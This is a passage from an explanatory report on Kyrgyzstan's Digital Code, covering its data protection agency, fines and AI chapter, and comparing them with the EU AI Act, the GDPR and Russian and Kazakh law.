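The Code sets the regulators' powers but lets the Cabinet choose which bodies hold them, so parliament does not have to amend the Code every time the government is reorganised. The drawback is that the Cabinet can also take powers away from a regulator that has become inconvenient. The drafters themselves complained in their note that existing law did not give the telecoms regulator a "truly independent" status.

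The State Agency for Personal Data Protection, which the government set up in 2021, is the authorised body for personal data. Before then, Kyrgyzstan had a data protection law but no body responsible for enforcing it. Under the old law, according to ICNL's guide, the agency handled complaints, issued binding instructions and could demand that an owner correct, block or delete data. In Kabar's *Personal data protection in Kyrgyzstan being improved* (2026), the agency's director, Almazbek Usenov, included government services among the uses of data that create new privacy risks. But the agency works under the Cabinet, whose ministries run many of those services.

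The decree of 30 April 2026 abolished the digital ministry and moved power closer to the president. The ministry's functions probably went to the Presidential Affairs Department (Управление делами Президента). *Decree atlas* names the Presidential Administration as the recipient, but it labels the recipient's pending regulations "UDP", the department's Russian initials. The catalogue also lists the transfer of Tunduk a day later to the state enterprise Infocom and the presidential body.

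The State Agency seems to have survived the change, since the National Investment Agency still named it as the authorised body in June 2026. But its task has become harder because, to inspect the state's main data exchange, this agency under the Cabinet must now question an organisation under the president, who appoints the Cabinet.

### Fines

Parliament adopted fines for data violations in April 2025, and they took effect on 23 November, before the Code did. 24.kg and ICNL's guide give these amounts, in som:

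| Offence | Individuals | Officials | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules on handling personal data | 7,500 | 10,000 | 65,000 |
| The same, again within a year | 25,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Illegal transfer abroad | 15,000 | 17,500 | 65,000 |
| The same, again within a year | 30,000 | 35,000 | 100,000 |

The highest fine is less than $1,400, which could hurt a small charity but would have little effect on a bank or a mobile operator. For eleven weeks, the State Agency could also impose a fine of 45,000 som for failing to register as a holder of personal data, a duty that the Code was about to abolish. It is unclear whether the amending law of 3 July 2026 changed any of these amounts.

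Fines are even weaker against state bodies, because a ministry that pays one only moves money within the public budget. The agency's power to order the deletion of data matters more in these cases.

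## How does the Code compare with EU and Russian law?

ICNL's slides describe the European approach as the basis of the Code's AI chapter. They list the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, among the Code's models, but do not list Russia.

### What the AI chapter keeps from the EU

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Cornelius (2025) interprets it in *A Comparative Perspective on the Future of Law in a Time of Artificial Intelligence* as mainly a measure to protect the EU's internal market, despite its many references to health, safety and human rights. Kyrgyzstan does not have to maintain a common market of 27 countries, so its text could be much shorter.

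The Code's chapter on AI keeps the EU AI Act's division into banned systems, high-risk systems and systems that must disclose that they are AI. It also keeps most of the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The main differences are in who applies these requirements and who checks:

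| | EU AI Act | Digital Code |
|---|---|---|
| Banned systems | Listed practices, such as subliminal manipulation | Any system with an unacceptable risk to human rights |
| High-risk systems | Certain regulated products and a list of uses, such as hiring | Any system that raises the risk to one of five interests |
| Who classifies | The provider, starting from the legal lists | The owner, starting from the five interests |
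| Conformity assessment | By an outside body for some systems, by the provider for most listed uses | Confirmation by the owner; probably no outside check for most systems |
| Supervision | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | Existing state bodies |
| General-purpose models | Separate duties for their providers | No separate duties in ICNL's slides |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | No known fine for a false danger rating |

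The figures for the highest EU fine come from the unofficial guide *EU AI Act compliance deadlines*.

### What the drafters dropped

In Kyrgyzstan, a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants could argue that the model only preserves an old bias and so raises no risk. An EU bank could not use that argument, because the EU's AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

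The EU does let providers argue that a system on the list is harmless, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But they must register the system in an EU database, and an authority can overrule them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry but kept the duty to register. Kyrgyz owners seem to have no similar duty, so a regulator wouldn't know which ratings to question.

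An open test has an advantage over a list because it can cover uses the legislators left out. The preamble to the AI Act says that systems for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The Kyrgyz tax service's planned audit system, however, could well be high-risk under the Code if rated honestly, since an audit can affect a company's constitutional rights.

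The Code and the Act differ less on conformity assessment than they first appear to, because the Act lets providers assess most of the listed uses themselves. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and some products, such as medical devices that already need an outside check. The 2026 amendments also clarify that manufacturers do not need an outside assessment merely because their product contains high-risk AI. To support the outside checks, the EU has to designate assessment bodies, monitor them and classify their expertise, and the amending regulation has an annex of codes for that purpose. The Kyrgyz drafters left this system out, with good reason, since the country has few AI specialists.

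The Code's lack of a supervisor is harder to justify. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities can investigate AI systems, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises some systems directly. It can inspect companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover. The EU also has a board of member states, an advisory forum and a scientific panel. Kyrgyzstan could do without these three bodies and still give one existing regulator the power to check danger ratings.

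EU supervision is not yet complete either. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that in practice a country can't start enforcement until it has set up its authority.

The Code's largest omission is general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In the EU, providers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. If a start-up in Bishkek builds a high-risk medical chatbot on a foreign model, it must document and explain the chatbot, but the Code apparently gives it no right to the information it needs from the model's developer. The drafters may have left out such a right because it would be difficult to enforce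 against a foreign company.

The Code is stricter than EU law in one respect, because it requires owners of high-risk systems to publish their technical documentation and test results. EU providers prepare technical documentation mainly for authorities and assessment bodies.

### The AI Act's timetable

The EU is introducing the AI Act in stages. The 2025 dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The later dates are from the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and reflect the July 2026 amendments.

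- **2 February 2025:** definitions and the original bans
- **2 August 2025:** duties for providers of new general-purpose models
- **2 August 2026:** most other rules
- **2 December 2026:** a ban on certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; labelling of output by generative systems already on the market before August 2026
- **2 August 2027:** duties for providers of older general-purpose models; at least one working regulatory sandbox in each member state, alone or shared
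- **2 December 2027:** requirements for the listed high-risk uses, postponed from 2 August 2026
- **2 August 2028:** requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, postponed from 2 August 2027
- **2 August 2030:** compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities

Kyrgyzstan's duties for high-risk systems took effect almost 22 months before the EU's will. The EU postponed its rules largely because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the European Commission's August 2025 deadline for the technical standards. Without those standards, companies do not know exactly what to do and authorities do not know what to check.

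Kyrgyz owners have the same problem. They have the Cabinet's requirements, but the detailed methods are supposed to come from professional associations that may not exist yet. The Kyrgyz government could start earlier partly because the consequences of a mistake are so small for an owner.

The amendments also bring the EU slightly closer to the Kyrgyz drafters' view that detailed procedures burden small companies. They soften the duty to train staff in AI and let smaller firms use a simplified form for technical documentation, but the EU has kept its lists, supervisors and fines.

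### The data rules and the GDPR

The Code is closer to the GDPR than to the AI Act. Its grounds for processing personal data almost match the six in the GDPR. The GDPR is stricter with the state, because public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks, and a public task must have a basis in law. The Kyrgyz public-task ground also covers "socially useful" tasks, which gives an official or a charity more room to argue that their processing is lawful.

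The rules on incidents are also very similar. Both laws allow 72 hours to notify the regulator and require an explanation for a late report. There are three differences:

- The Kyrgyz duty also covers incidents that harm digital resilience without affecting personal data.
- A Kyrgyz processor has 48 hours to notify the owner, whereas the GDPR requires notice "without undue delay".
- The GDPR requires organisations to warn the people affected if the risk to them is high. ICNL's slides mention no such duty.

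Protection by design is clearly borrowed. The Jogorku Kenesh note describes the Russian term in the draft as a translation of "privacy by design", though it cites accepted international practice in general, not the GDPR. The Code goes further than the GDPR on staffing by requiring every organisation with more than ten employees to appoint someone responsible for processing. The GDPR requires a data protection officer mainly in public bodies and in organisations that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale.

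Kyrgyz and EU law differ most in the independence of the regulator. Article 52 of the GDPR requires complete independence, and governments may dismiss a regulator's members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2010, under the EU's earlier data protection law, the Court of Justice ruled against Germany because its state governments supervised the authorities that oversaw private companies. The court held that the risk of political influence was enough to breach the independence requirement. Kyrgyzstan's State Agency for Personal Data Protection works under the Cabinet and would almost certainly fail that test.

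The GDPR also allows much larger fines than Kyrgyz law. Its maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. €20 million is about 17,000 times Kyrgyzstan's highest administrative fine for a data violation and more than 3,000 times its highest criminal fine for misusing information about someone's private life.

Dzhusupov cites a 2022 study that found Kyrgyzstan had clearly modelled its legislation on the GDPR. The study is by the Civil Initiative on Internet Policy, the foundation that helped write the Code. It predates the Code's adoption, so it cannot be evidence about the adopted text. The original Kyrgyz law dates from 2008, so it could not have been modelled on the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016.

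### State access to data in the EU

Dzhusupov cites the GDPR's preamble to argue that agencies should open a case before asking for data, and treats this as the main difference between EU and Kyrgyz law. This overstates the contrast, because an EU directive has required payment providers since 2024 to report certain cross-border payments to tax authorities routinely, without prior suspicion of the people involved. However, the EU requires such schemes to be necessary and proportionate, and courts can strike them down.

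The contrast is stronger for communications. Dzhusupov discusses three judgments of the Court of Justice:

- *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep data on everyone's calls and location for between six months and two years.
- *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) required a court or an independent body to approve access in advance, except in urgent cases, and required the authorities to notify the people affected once this no longer endangered the investigation.
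- *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed general retention only during a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and under independent review.

Article 130 of the Code requires a court order for a particular case and a fixed period, which comes close to the EU standard on access. Dzhusupov does not mention any Kyrgyz duty to tell people about the access afterwards. National governments in the EU have resisted each of the judgments, so EU practice is less consistent than the judgments suggest.

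### Estonia, Singapore and Japan

ICNL's slides also name Estonia as a model for digital government and Singapore as a model for the digital economy and regulatory sandboxes, but they do not link either country to particular articles of the Code. Kyrgyzstan does have a technical link to Estonia, because Tunduk runs on X-Road, data exchange software that Estonia developed.

The slides credit Japan for the Code's approach to de-identification. Japanese law lets companies use anonymised data without consent, but they must publish the categories of information the data contain, and recipients must not try to identify anyone. The slides mention neither safeguard. If the Code omits them, it adopts Japan's permission to use such data without much of the protection.

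### Russia

Russia had no dedicated AI statute when Kazakhstan passed one in November 2025. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) calls the Kazakh act the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia and Kyrgyzstan. The Kyrgyz Code is older, but presumably does not count because only one of its chapters covers AI. It is unclear whether Russia passed a general AI law during 2026.

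Until then, Russia relied on a national AI strategy from 2019, rules for particular sectors and a 2020 law on experimental legal regimes, which suspend certain legal requirements for companies testing new technology. These regimes resemble special regulation under the Code, and the Russian law also normally limited them to three years. The similarity alone does not show that the drafters copied Russia. According to the Jogorku Kenesh note, the Kyrgyz limit is based on the average investment cycle in the industry, and ICNL's slides associate sandboxes with Singapore.

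Since September 2015, Russia has required anyone who collects its citizens' personal data to store them in databases in Russia. The Kyrgyz draft instead listed the only grounds on which local storage could be required, so data localisation would be the exception. How broad that exception is depends on the grounds that parliament adopted.

Russia's security service has direct access to communications through SORM, a system of interception equipment that operators must install. Russian law requires a court order, but officers don't have to show it to the operator. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found this arrangement particularly open to abuse. Operators must also store the content of messages and calls for up to six months.

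Kyrgyzstan's interception system is also called SORM and is older than the Code. Russian practice most likely matters here. If Kyrgyz officers can connect to a network without going through the operator, the operator cannot refuse them when they have no court order, and compliance with Article 130 depends on the officers' own restraint.

The best-documented link to Russia is the domestic market's dependence on Russian and Kazakh standards for digital signatures, which the drafters wanted to weaken. According to the Jogorku Kenesh note, Kyrgyzstan had not fully built its own signature infrastructure. The Code partly addresses this with a procedure for recognising foreign signatures and similar services. ICNL's slides compare this procedure to the EU's eIDAS regulation and a United Nations model law on identity management. It could give Kyrgyz companies more suppliers, but it does not by itself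 create a domestic standard.

Kyrgyzstan and Russia also belong to the Commonwealth of Independent States, whose Interparliamentary Assembly writes model laws that members may copy, adapt or ignore. Neither the note nor the slides name a model law or a Russian statute as a source for the Code. Russian law may still have influenced the drafters, who worked in Russian and in a related legal tradition, but neither document contains direct evidence that it did.

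### Kazakhstan and the region

Kazakhstan passed two separate acts: *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), dated 17 November 2025, and a Digital Code (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2026), adopted on 9 January 2026 and due to take effect that July. The AI law names its bans more concretely than the Kyrgyz chapter seems to. According to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*, they include manipulation, discrimination and emotion recognition without consent, and anything made with AI must be labelled. But Chambers' *Digital Compliance 2026* reports "systemic inconsistencies" among the new digital laws, such as in their treatment of recommender systems. This partly supports the Kyrgyz drafters' case for a single text. A draft Central Asian agreement on digital policy and AI followed in September 2026 and could eventually bring the two countries' rules closer together.
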